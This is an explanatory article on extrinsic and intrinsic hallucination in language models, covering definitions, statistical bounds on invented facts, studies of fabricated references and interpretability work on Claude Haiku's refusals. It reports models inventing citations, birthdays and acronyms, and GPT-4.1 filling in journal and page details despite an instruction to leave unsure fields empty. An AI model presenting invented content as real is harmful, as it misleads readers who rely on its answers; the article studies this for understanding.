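# Extrinsic hallucination in language models and why readers believe it

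## What extrinsic hallucination is and how it differs from intrinsic hallucination

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Researchers call its output a "hallucination" when it is fluent but not supported by the source it should be based on. That source may be a document the user supplied, the model's training text, or the world itself. The two main kinds of hallucination are extrinsic and intrinsic.

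In 2023, Alkaissi and McFarlane reported testing ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, as an aid to scientific writing. Some of its prose on biological subjects was accurate. When they asked for evidence, it listed five references dated to the early 2000s. None of the titles existed, and the index numbers beside them, from the medical database PubMed, belonged to unrelated papers. The philosopher Fisher (2024) cites this among the early reports of ChatGPT referring to works that do not exist. The references are extrinsic hallucinations because they were not in the request and did not correspond to real papers that the training text could have mentioned. They are also fabrications, meaning specific invented items presented as real.

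*Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) gives an example of intrinsic hallucination. A user asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and the model receives the question along with a passage giving the height as 330 metres, or 1,083 feet. The model answers 1,083 metres, misrepresenting the passage by attaching the wrong unit to the number. Anyone with the passage can catch this error in seconds, whereas exposing the five references required someone to search for them.

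### How a language model produces text

Both errors come from the same process. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability of each possible next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. In Fisher's example, "cat" and "postman" are both probable continuations of "The dog barks at the", and a random component selects between them. The program adds the selected token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

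No step in this loop checks the sentence against the facts. The output is still often true, because "Paris" follows "The capital of France is" far more often in the training text than "Berlin" does. But when the training text contains little or nothing about a subject, the model still computes a probable next token and so produces an answer.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, describe how OpenAI used human feedback at this point to make ChatGPT's answers more useful and accurate and to keep out harmful material. They also object to calling a false answer a software bug. A system that works by detecting general patterns responds correctly to most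 prompts, but it will inevitably make mistakes on content that fits those patterns poorly.

Many products now add retrieval, in which a search component fetches documents, for example from the web, and includes them in the model's input. The reader can then check the answer against those documents. Retrieval also makes intrinsic hallucination possible, because the answer can misstate what the documents say. The Eiffel Tower passage in Brunello's example was a retrieved document.

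Abstention is declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", instead of guessing. In October 2023, Fisher prompted ChatGPT about an invented incident in which the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. The reply included an edge hidden under foliage, waiting press photographers, and Major climbing out soaked and smiling. In November, the same prompt produced a reply that no such incident was on record.

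A source is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* explains this with a weather forecast. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. A calibrated source can therefore be wrong often, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low.

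### The definition of 2020

"Hallucination" was at first a positive term in computer vision, where it meant filling in image detail that a camera had not captured (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*). Machine translation researchers then used it to mean an error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces that use to work on translations that were disconnected from the source sentence.

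The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination became standard through research on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call a summary hallucinated if it contains any stretch of words that the input document does not support. Paraphrases of the document and anything a reader can infer from it do not count as hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in it.

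Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article names Khan, as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, and it discusses the office of mayor, but nowhere does it report that Khan had held the office. This is intrinsic. Another system announced the election of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions UKIP and Goldsmith, and no Nigel, so the first name is extrinsic. (UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, which suggests that the name leaked in from other news stories.)

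To find out how common such errors were, Maynez and colleagues randomly selected 500 articles from the test portion of a BBC collection, in which each article comes with a one-sentence introductory summary written by a journalist. Four systems each summarised the 500 articles, which, with the journalists' summaries, made 2,500 pairs of article and summary. Three trained annotators examined every pair, marked the words that the article did not support, and labelled each marked passage as intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one of its words.

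By that test, 73% to 79% of summaries contained a hallucination, depending on the system. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 63% to 72% of summaries, and intrinsic ones in 17% to 20%. Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the hallucinated summaries were nevertheless true. Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

Two scoring rules raise the share of errors in that last figure, though hardly by enough to change the overall conclusion. The annotators judged whole sentences, so a summary with one correct addition and one false one counted as false. A summary also counted as true only when all three annotators agreed that it was.

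By the same definition, 77% of the journalists' sentences were hallucinated, nearly always extrinsically, though Maynez and colleagues presumed them to be accurate. A journalist introducing a story adds what readers need to know, whether or not it appears later in the article. The systems were trained on thousands of these sentences and evidently learned to add information too, but without the journalists' knowledge of what was true.

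These rates are out of date. The four systems date from 2020 or before, each did a single task, and only one started from a pretrained model. That one had the largest share of summaries faithful to the article, 27%, and also the largest share that were unfaithful but true, 8%. The experiment's vocabulary is still in use, and there is still disagreement over whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues thought it was not, and were willing to accept additions that improved the summary and agreed with background knowledge.

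### When there is no document

In their survey, Ji and colleagues extended the two definitions to other kinds of text generation. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary gives 2021 as the year American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine and the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their example is a summary reporting that China had begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the article mentioned trials but not China.

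Whether a hallucination is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what counts as the source, which Ji and colleagues found varied by task. The source is the article for a summary and the table for a program that turns tables into prose. For a chatbot, it may be the conversation so far, plus any background text the system was given. Question answering had no standard definition at the time, and most of the work treated world knowledge as the source.

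Treating the world as the source makes "hallucination" mean the same as "error", because every false statement then contradicts the source. Ji and colleagues had tried to keep hallucination and error apart by using "faithfulness" only for agreement with the source provided and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge. That separation became hard to maintain once people were asking chatbots questions with no document attached. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), by Huang and colleagues, dropped it and made factual error a type of hallucination. Brunello illustrates this type with the claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon.

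*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2022 survey's two categories but changes what each is checked against. Several researchers, including Ziwei Ji, worked on both papers. In *HalluLens*, intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the input. Extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. The paper treats factual error, a mismatch between output and the world, as separate from both, so a model can make a factual error without hallucinating.

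Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. When someone asks it in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, it answers Tokyo, in 2021. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but the training data supports it. Bang and colleagues therefore class it as a factual error and not as a hallucination.

A user asks a language model about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model replies that the shop is known for its unique collections of novels. This is an extrinsic hallucination because nothing in the question or the training data supports the description.

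A true statement can also be an intrinsic hallucination. For example, a user might supply a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and ask where they took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, it is correct about the world but contradicts the document, which is what the question was about.

Bang and colleagues want to separate hallucination from factual error because the remedies differ. Abstention prevents hallucinated content but doesn't increase what a model can answer correctly. Retrieval helps with factual error by supplying newer or missing facts. A benchmark that mixes the two problems cannot show which remedy worked. They add that the facts of the world are sometimes in dispute, whereas a model's training data is a fixed body of text.

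A model's training data is fixed, but few people can read it because developers of commercial models rarely publish it. Brunello points out that the only precise way to map what a model has absorbed from this data is to ask it questions and check the answers by hand. Bang and colleagues had to use stand-ins in their tests, treating Wikipedia as material that a model has certainly seen and made-up entities as material it cannot have seen.

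Their definition counts content as supported if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that repeats a popular myth from that data is not hallucinating. Readers who want the truth may find this strange, but it isolates the behaviour in the bookstore example, where the model gives a detailed answer that nothing in its training data supports.

### One date, several verdicts

The mayoral article shows how much the definitions differ. It never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one from another system, a version of the early model GPT-2 adapted to the task, both correctly give it as 2016.

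Maynez and colleagues class the "2016" as an extrinsic hallucination because the document does not contain it, and as a factual one because it is true. They attribute it to background knowledge acquired in training. If they are right, the date is not extrinsic under the HalluLens definition, because the training data supports it. However, Bang and colleagues describe intrinsic hallucination as covering content that contradicts the input "or is not supported by" it, so a strict reader could call the date intrinsic because it is missing from the input. The same correct date can therefore be an extrinsic hallucination, an intrinsic one or no hallucination at all, depending on the definition and how strictly it is read.

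Both senses are still in use. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, uses the input-based one and notes that extrinsic content is often accurate. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the two, giving the example of a "Parisian Tiger" that hunters supposedly wiped out in 1885. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the sense based on training data and shows that a model can hallucinate extrinsically even about matters its training data covers well, which the bookstore example may obscure. If the training text has the right date and the model outputs a different one, nothing in that text supports the model's answer.

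The labels also get swapped. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit of invented references, Naser (2026) summarises HalluLens as tying intrinsic hallucination to the training data and extrinsic hallucination to the input. Bang and colleagues define them the other way round in HalluLens. The mistake doesn't affect the audit, because Naser classes invented references as extrinsic, which is correct under either sense, but it could mislead readers who take their definitions from the paper.

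To resolve the confusion, Liu and colleagues propose that researchers state the standard they use to judge truth. In their example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation would call this a hallucination, but a researcher in general question answering would not. They say each researcher relies on an unstated "reference world model", W, which determines what counts as true, and on a policy, P, for resolving conflicts between sources. A function T then rates each claim c in an output y, given the input x, as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim.

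Making W and P explicit would clear up many arguments, including over what "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means. But the definition requires a claim to be false, and fabricated details often can't be checked. In one of their examples, a model says that Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, has a population of two million. They rate that claim "unknown", so taken alone it would not count as a hallucination. For studying invented content, it is better to test whether a claim is supported than whether it is false.

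From here on, extrinsic hallucination means content that neither the model's input nor its training data supports. This follows the definition in HalluLens, except that HalluLens says "not consistent with" the training data. "Not supported by" fits the paper's own example better, because no training text mentions Storyhouse and so none contradicts its existence. Intrinsic hallucination means content that contradicts or misrepresents the text the model was given. A factual error is a statement that is false about the world, whatever the training data contains. Content is grounded if an identifiable source supports it.

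### What a reader can check

A reader can catch an intrinsic hallucination by comparing the answer with the source text. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that software can often do this too, by testing whether the source implies or contradicts the statement. An extrinsic hallucination introduces something the input never mentioned, so exposing it takes outside knowledge or a search.

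Readers cannot check a statement against the training data, so they check it against the world. This can show whether the statement is false, but readers have to infer that it was also unsupported. A search that finds nothing takes longer than one that finds something, and it is less conclusive. For references, the inference is fairly safe. If no catalogue lists a paper and the journal's volume for that year has something else on the cited page, the model almost certainly had no source for it. The inference is weaker for a small bookshop, because plenty of real shops leave little trace online.

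Naser describes how a fabricated reference that gets past peer review enters the scholarly record, where later authors copy it. If those papers end up in a future model's training data, the same reference in that model's output would have textual support. It would no longer be an extrinsic hallucination under the definition, even though it would still be false.

An extrinsic hallucination can also be true by luck. Suppose a user asks in which month a village library opened, and no training text mentions the library. A model that picks a month at random will be right about one time in twelve. The correct answer has no more support in the training text than the eleven wrong ones, so it is still an extrinsic hallucination. A reader who checks it will find that it is right and may then trust the model's next answer too much.

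A model may give the correct answer only some of the time, even when its training data contains that answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. When asked repeatedly in identical words, the model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The correct answer is supported by the training data, so it is not a hallucination under the definition, even though the model produced it partly by chance. The definition classifies statements by their support and does not capture how reliably a model produces them. Measuring that reliability requires asking the same question more than once.

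Papers differ on how to treat outdated facts. Bang and colleagues exclude them, as the Tokyo answer shows, while Brunello, following an earlier classification, lists outdated information among the causes of hallucination. The distinction will matter little to someone who was told the wrong host city, but it is worth keeping because an outdated answer was once true and has a source that somebody can find and date, whereas the description of Storyhouse never had a source.

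### The dispute over the name

Many people accept the concept but dislike the word "hallucination". Ji and colleagues defend it by analogy with psychology, where a hallucination is a perception that feels real but has no stimulus. Hallucinated text likewise seems to be based on something real and is hard to recognise at first glance. Taken literally, the analogy suits extrinsic hallucination better, because intrinsic hallucination misreads a document that exists, which is closer to an optical illusion.

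Pantsar and Fabry think the comparison fails on any interpretation. They argue that psychologists and philosophers disagree about what hallucinations are, so the metaphor explains one poorly understood thing with another. Hallucinations are also conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Finally, hallucinating is a kind of perception, whereas producing text is an action. OpenAI kept using the word even after conceding, in a footnote to its technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model, that it may suggest human qualities.

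Clinicians and some journalists favour "confabulation" as a replacement for "hallucination". *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes confabulations in people as false memories that fill a gap, most often in conditions with severe memory loss such as dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome. The person does not intend to deceive and usually believes the account. The term describes the invented references rather well, since they also fill a gap with something plausible. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more precise metaphor can improve understanding among researchers and the public, and may suggest where the research should go next.

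Pantsar and Fabry reply that confabulation is no better defined than hallucination. In the memory-based sense, it also involves seeming to remember an event from one's own past, and a chatbot has no such past. The word also has a narrower technical use already, which is a more practical problem. In research on semantic entropy, a confabulation is an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, so a fabricated reference that was identical on every run would not qualify.

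In 2024, Hicks and colleagues proposed another term, "bullshit", borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a liar cares about the truth and wants to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. As Pantsar and Fabry recount the proposal, "hard" bullshit is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and "soft" bullshit is not. ChatGPT produces at least the soft variety. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of the argument in Scientific American, adds that this holds "even when it says true things", and that misleading terms cause people to misunderstand how the technology works. The name's main merit is that it draws attention to the fact that the model produces true and false sentences by the same process.

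Fisher agrees in part. She worries that indifference may itself be a state of mind, and that something without intentions cannot be a speaker, any more than the wind is asking for quiet when it whistles through the trees. She therefore defines bullshit without referring to minds. In her sense, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a factual claim without first assessing whether the claim is true. She argues that models can do this but don't have to, and the reply about John Major in November 2023 seemed to her a sign that some check had been added since October. She does not know what had changed, and a single pair of conversations is weak evidence, but her argument depends only on such a check being possible.

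Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects to the label "bullshit" as a blanket moral judgement and asks for concepts that identify specific kinds of problematic output. Pantsar and Fabry reject the label, as they do the other two, and ask what would be lost by giving up all mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes.

Routledge's complaint is persuasive when the task is to count errors. If everything a model produces is bullshit, the word cannot distinguish an invented court case from a real one, as readers need to do. "Confabulation" would work well enough, but it already has a narrower meaning. "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but nearly all of the measurements use it, and it does little harm once "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" are defined relative to a specific source.

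## Why training on text produces invented facts

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to respond only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this exchange to introduce a mathematical argument about the source of such answers. They published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three different answers to one question suggest a cause other than mistakes in the training text, though models do repeat those too. The argument is that a model that predicts text well will invent details like these even if every sentence it was trained on is true.

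The claim that pretraining produces errors needs a proof because some models never make any. A model that always outputs "I don't know" is never wrong, and neither is one that only repeats passages from error-free training text. But both are bad at predicting new text, which is the aim of pretraining. A model that exactly matched the distribution of real text would also avoid errors, but it would need an impossibly large amount of training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore study models that predict well after training on a finite amount.

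### From writing text to judging it

The proof shows that if a model is bad at judging whether a given text is valid, it must also be bad at writing valid text.

The set of all plausible texts is divided into V, the valid texts, and E, the errors. A sentence giving someone's birthday belongs to V if the date is correct and to E otherwise. The training text follows a probability distribution p and is assumed to contain no errors, so p gives E zero probability. The pretrained model is a second distribution, p̂, which training has brought close to p. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

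In the judging task, half the items are valid texts drawn from p and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Guessing at random would give the wrong answer about half the time.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues count a text as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. The share of the test that this rule gets wrong is err_iiv, in which "iiv" stands for "is it valid". They then prove that

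err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The factor of two comes from the two ways of misjudging an item, one of which is to accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model accepts an error only if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates any error it accepts at least twice as often as that error appears in the test.

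The rule's other possible mistake is to reject a valid text. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 10% of real text, and so 5% of the test. If δ is zero, 10% of the model's output also lies below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, which adds up to at most |V|/|E| for all of them. The rest of the 10% must be errors, again about twice the share of the test that the rule got wrong.

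### A birthday the model has never seen

When the model is given a question, V and E contain the possible answers to it. For a birthday, V has two members, the correct date and "I don't know", and E has the 364 wrong dates. So |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005.

Suppose the training text never includes this person's birthday, and the answers to such questions in real text are always dates. The training text gives no evidence for one date over another, so a calibrated model assigns each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. Its only error is rejecting the correct date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Nothing lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 0.005 − 0, or about 0.99.

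A direct calculation agrees with the bound, since a date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365. The bound is more useful because it also covers models that give some dates a higher probability than others. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the birthday as if it were drawn at random after training, since training cannot depend on a birthday that the training text doesn't contain. The model will then misjudge half the test on average, whichever dates it gives a higher probability.

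Adding honest admissions of ignorance to the training text only partly reduces invented facts. If half the answers to these questions in the training text are "I don't know", a calibrated model gives that answer half the time and invents a date the other half. In the calculation above, err_iiv falls to 1/4 and the bound falls to about 0.49.

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text is true, so it doesn't support any false answer the model generates. These answers are therefore extrinsic hallucinations, unless they contradict something in the question.

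### Why good predictors are calibrated

The bound is informative only if δ is small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives lower probability to text that people wrote. Suppose a model generates texts above the threshold more often than they occur in real text. Scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor would then reduce the penalty, so training could still improve the model. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the rate at which the penalty changes as this scaling begins. A model flexible enough to make the adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

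OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 provide some evidence of this. They show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. But the plots are for multiple-choice questions, and the proof concerns the probabilities of whole statements, which are much harder to measure.

The argument applies to any model fitted to the distribution of real text, regardless of the type of neural network or whether the model produces one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that hallucination comes merely from autocomplete starting a sentence it cannot finish correctly.

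### Facts that appear once

A real training corpus contains some people's birthdays but not others. Predicting a model's overall error rate requires knowing how often it will be asked for a missing birthday, and nobody can count the missing ones directly.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate this kind of quantity, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next bird is a new species is 20 in 100. If she has seen many species only once, there are probably many more she hasn't seen.

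In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) applied the estimate to facts. Their example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. They call such facts arbitrary because no rule lets anyone infer them from other text. Systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, and there is no statistical reason to get them wrong. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate close to or above the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If half of the facts about lunches appear exactly once, about half or more of the lunches the model reports will be invented.

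The 2025 paper derives this result from its own bound and extends it to models that receive questions and can abstain. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Strictly, the 20% is a share of all the times the text states a birthday, just as the birdwatcher's percentage is a share of all the birds.

In the proof, the errors fall on birthdays the model has never seen, not on those it has seen once, which only indicate how many unseen birthdays there are. To show that the bound can hardly be raised, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that memorises every birthday in its training text, including those that appear once. For the others, it abstains at the rate found in real text and otherwise picks a random date. The program is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is close to the share of facts seen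 once.

The exact theorem also subtracts a margin for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the margin is about half a percentage point, so the guaranteed error rate in the birthday example is about 19%. With a million examples, the margin is 12 points, and the guaranteed rate falls to about 8%.

At the other extreme, every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the share seen once is zero, and the minimum error rate given by the bound is also zero. Models do rarely get capitals wrong, or Einstein's birthday. But an ordinary person's date of birth may appear only once, in a newspaper obituary.

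Collecting more text would not necessarily eliminate facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. Developers also delete duplicates from their training text, which may leave only one mention of a fact that originally had two.

### What the bounds leave open

Neither proof shows that every language model must hallucinate, despite the title of the 2024 paper. Kalai and colleagues write that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", which are models that have had only pretraining. They describe a simple program that avoids hallucinating by answering what it can from a database and a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

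The bound allows for a model that makes no errors. Suppose a model answers every birthday question with "I don't know", when real text always gives a date. All of its output is above the threshold and none of the real text is, so δ is 1 and the right-hand side of the bound is below zero. The model no longer imitates the text it learned from. Post-training can move a model in that direction, though many of the tests used to compare models give no credit for abstaining.

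Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models simple enough to control fully. They took film facts from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and trained bigram models, which generate each item using only the one before it. These models hallucinate by recombining real items, such as a film and the wrong director. As Miao and Kearns raised the share of facts seen once from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It rose only half as fast as the share of facts seen once, but miscalibration also rose, and the theory subtracts miscalibration from the bound.

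They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a share of the training examples, sometimes as little as 5%. This concentrates probability on facts the model has already learned. Hallucination fell by up to 40%. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups, some of which used larger language models trained on short biographies.

A model has to be miscalibrated to beat the bound, but only miscalibration in the right direction helps. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeats the bigram experiment with a different source of miscalibration, the random noise that some developers add during training to protect the privacy of people in the data. More noise led to more hallucination, and repeating examples reduced hallucination only modestly and unevenly.

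Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain why giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent falsehoods. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training text. This is close to extrinsic hallucination, including guesses that happen to be true, but it also covers new statements that follow from the training text. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that true statements are rare and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Under those assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly produce some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated.

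Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones. Any unseen statement then has at most a one in a thousand chance of being true. A model that spreads its probability over many of them will mostly produce falsehoods, and one that concentrates it on a single statement will almost certainly choose a false one. With these numbers, one of their theorems gives 99% confidence that at least 90% of the model's new statements are false.

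Das and Srivastava also prove bounds that hold however large the training corpus is. One version of Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound weakened as the corpus grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. The new bounds depend on how often the model innovates, so more text could still help if it gives the model less occasion to innovate. The bounds also don't constrain a model that abstains on everything it hasn't seen. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination even if the model continues to innovate.

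Their experiment adds little support. They trained small models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new text closely tracked the share of hallucinations. But they counted a text as a hallucination if a judge thought it could not be a review, which is a better test for gibberish than for false claims.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true suits birthdays, but not every subject. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under this assumption no model could make scientific discoveries. In science, existing knowledge makes some untested ideas much more plausible than others. If each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them can expect one discovery for every hallucination. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to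 propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct discoveries. Going beyond the training text is therefore valuable where there is a pattern to follow, but a stranger's date of birth follows none.

### The puzzle of invented references

The theory is weakest at explaining invented references, the best-known kind of hallucination. Authors want people to find their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on personal web pages, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists. Few references should appear only once in the training text, so Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical need for models to invent them.

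This is consistent with the bound, which is a minimum that other causes can add to. Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks store publication details less reliably than a database. They illustrate the general problem with trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. Its prediction is the same when the sentence begins with "He", although "her mind" should follow in one case and "his mind" in the other. Across the two versions it will therefore be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

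If storage is the problem, a model should reproduce references more accurately when it has seen them more often. Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without web access, to recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Niimi looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar and used citation counts as a rough measure of how often a paper's details appear in training text. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 were to real papers but had some wrong details, and 17 were to papers that did not exist.

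Niimi scored each reference 2 if it was correct, 1 if it was partly wrong and 0 if it was invented. References with more citations than the median of 818 averaged 1.245, and the rest averaged 0.725. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of citation count on accuracy, because invented papers have no citations and so presumably fall into the lower group. If all 17 invented references did, the real papers in that group averaged about 1.09, and most of the gap disappears.

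A second analysis avoids the problem by using only real papers and measuring how closely the wording of each generated reference matches the real one. The match correlates strongly with the logarithm of the citation count (0.75). Niimi estimates that GPT-4.1 starts to shift from inventing details to recalling them at around 90 citations, and that recall becomes nearly word for word at around 1,250. The model almost perfectly reproduced the reference for a paper with 12 authors and more than 75,000 citations. The exact thresholds deserve little weight because they come from one model, one field and fewer than 100 papers.

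The study therefore gives good evidence that GPT-4.1 recalls famous papers more accurately. It gives weaker evidence on whether the model invents references in place of obscure papers, because an invented reference usually can't be matched to a real paper that the model failed to recall. Some invented references appear to be composites. For example, when Niimi asked for papers on a method of customer analysis in marketing, GPT-4.1 produced one whose authors, title and journal seem to come partly from different real publications.

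In references to real papers, titles and first authors became accurate at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journal names did so only from about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. This is roughly what we would expect if accuracy depends on repetition, since people mention a paper's title and first author in many places but give its page numbers only in reference lists. It also suggests that the argument about publicity is too simple in treating a reference as one fact. Still, a paper with 1,000 citations has had its details printed many times, so GPT-4.1 evidently needs far more repetition than the ideal memoriser in the proof, which needs only one example.

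Repetition can also make a model confuse similar papers. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote two famous papers with almost the same title, and GPT-4.1 wrongly credited them with a third, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi thinks the model merged their work with surveys of the same subject.

The year of publication showed no relation to citations. Niimi proposes that the model estimates when a topic was popular and picks a year to match. A simpler explanation may be the prompt's request for recent papers and its template, which used 2023 as the sample year. In all four errors that Niimi prints beside the real references, the wrong date is 2023.

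The same prompt included an instruction to leave a field empty if GPT-4.1 was unsure. In all four of those errors, it filled in a journal, a volume and page numbers anyway. The bounds for pretrained models cannot explain that, because GPT-4.1 had also been post-trained and was explicitly allowed to abstain.

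## Why assistants answer when they do not know

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it didn't know.

The bounds on pretrained models explain where such inventions come from. But these assistants had also been through post-training, which developers use partly to teach them to decline questions like this one. Researchers have looked for the reason they still answer, both inside the models and in the tests developers use to compare them.

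### Declining by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, can either guess or decline to answer. When it receives the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it guesses "Pickleball". When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happens inside Haiku before the apology begins. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers can break down into "features", patterns that become active in response to something recognisable, such as a particular person or a type of sentence. Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable approximation of Haiku from such features and mapped which ones strengthen or weaken others. They then tested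 the map by turning features up or down in Haiku itself and checking how the answer changed.

Haiku's apology about Batkin depends on a group of features labelled "can't answer". This group is active by default because features that respond to any chat between a user and an assistant switch it on. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. Features related to sport push Haiku towards naming a sport, but the push towards an apology is stronger.

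If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for the basketball player activate another group of features, which represent known names and known answers. This second group suppresses the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues produced a fabrication by interfering with this mechanism. When they turned up the known-name and known-answer features during the question about Batkin, Haiku's output changed from an apology to a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned down the known-answer features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

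Other interventions failed, such as turning up the unfamiliar-name features to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The successful ones required changes much larger than the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples come from that quarter.

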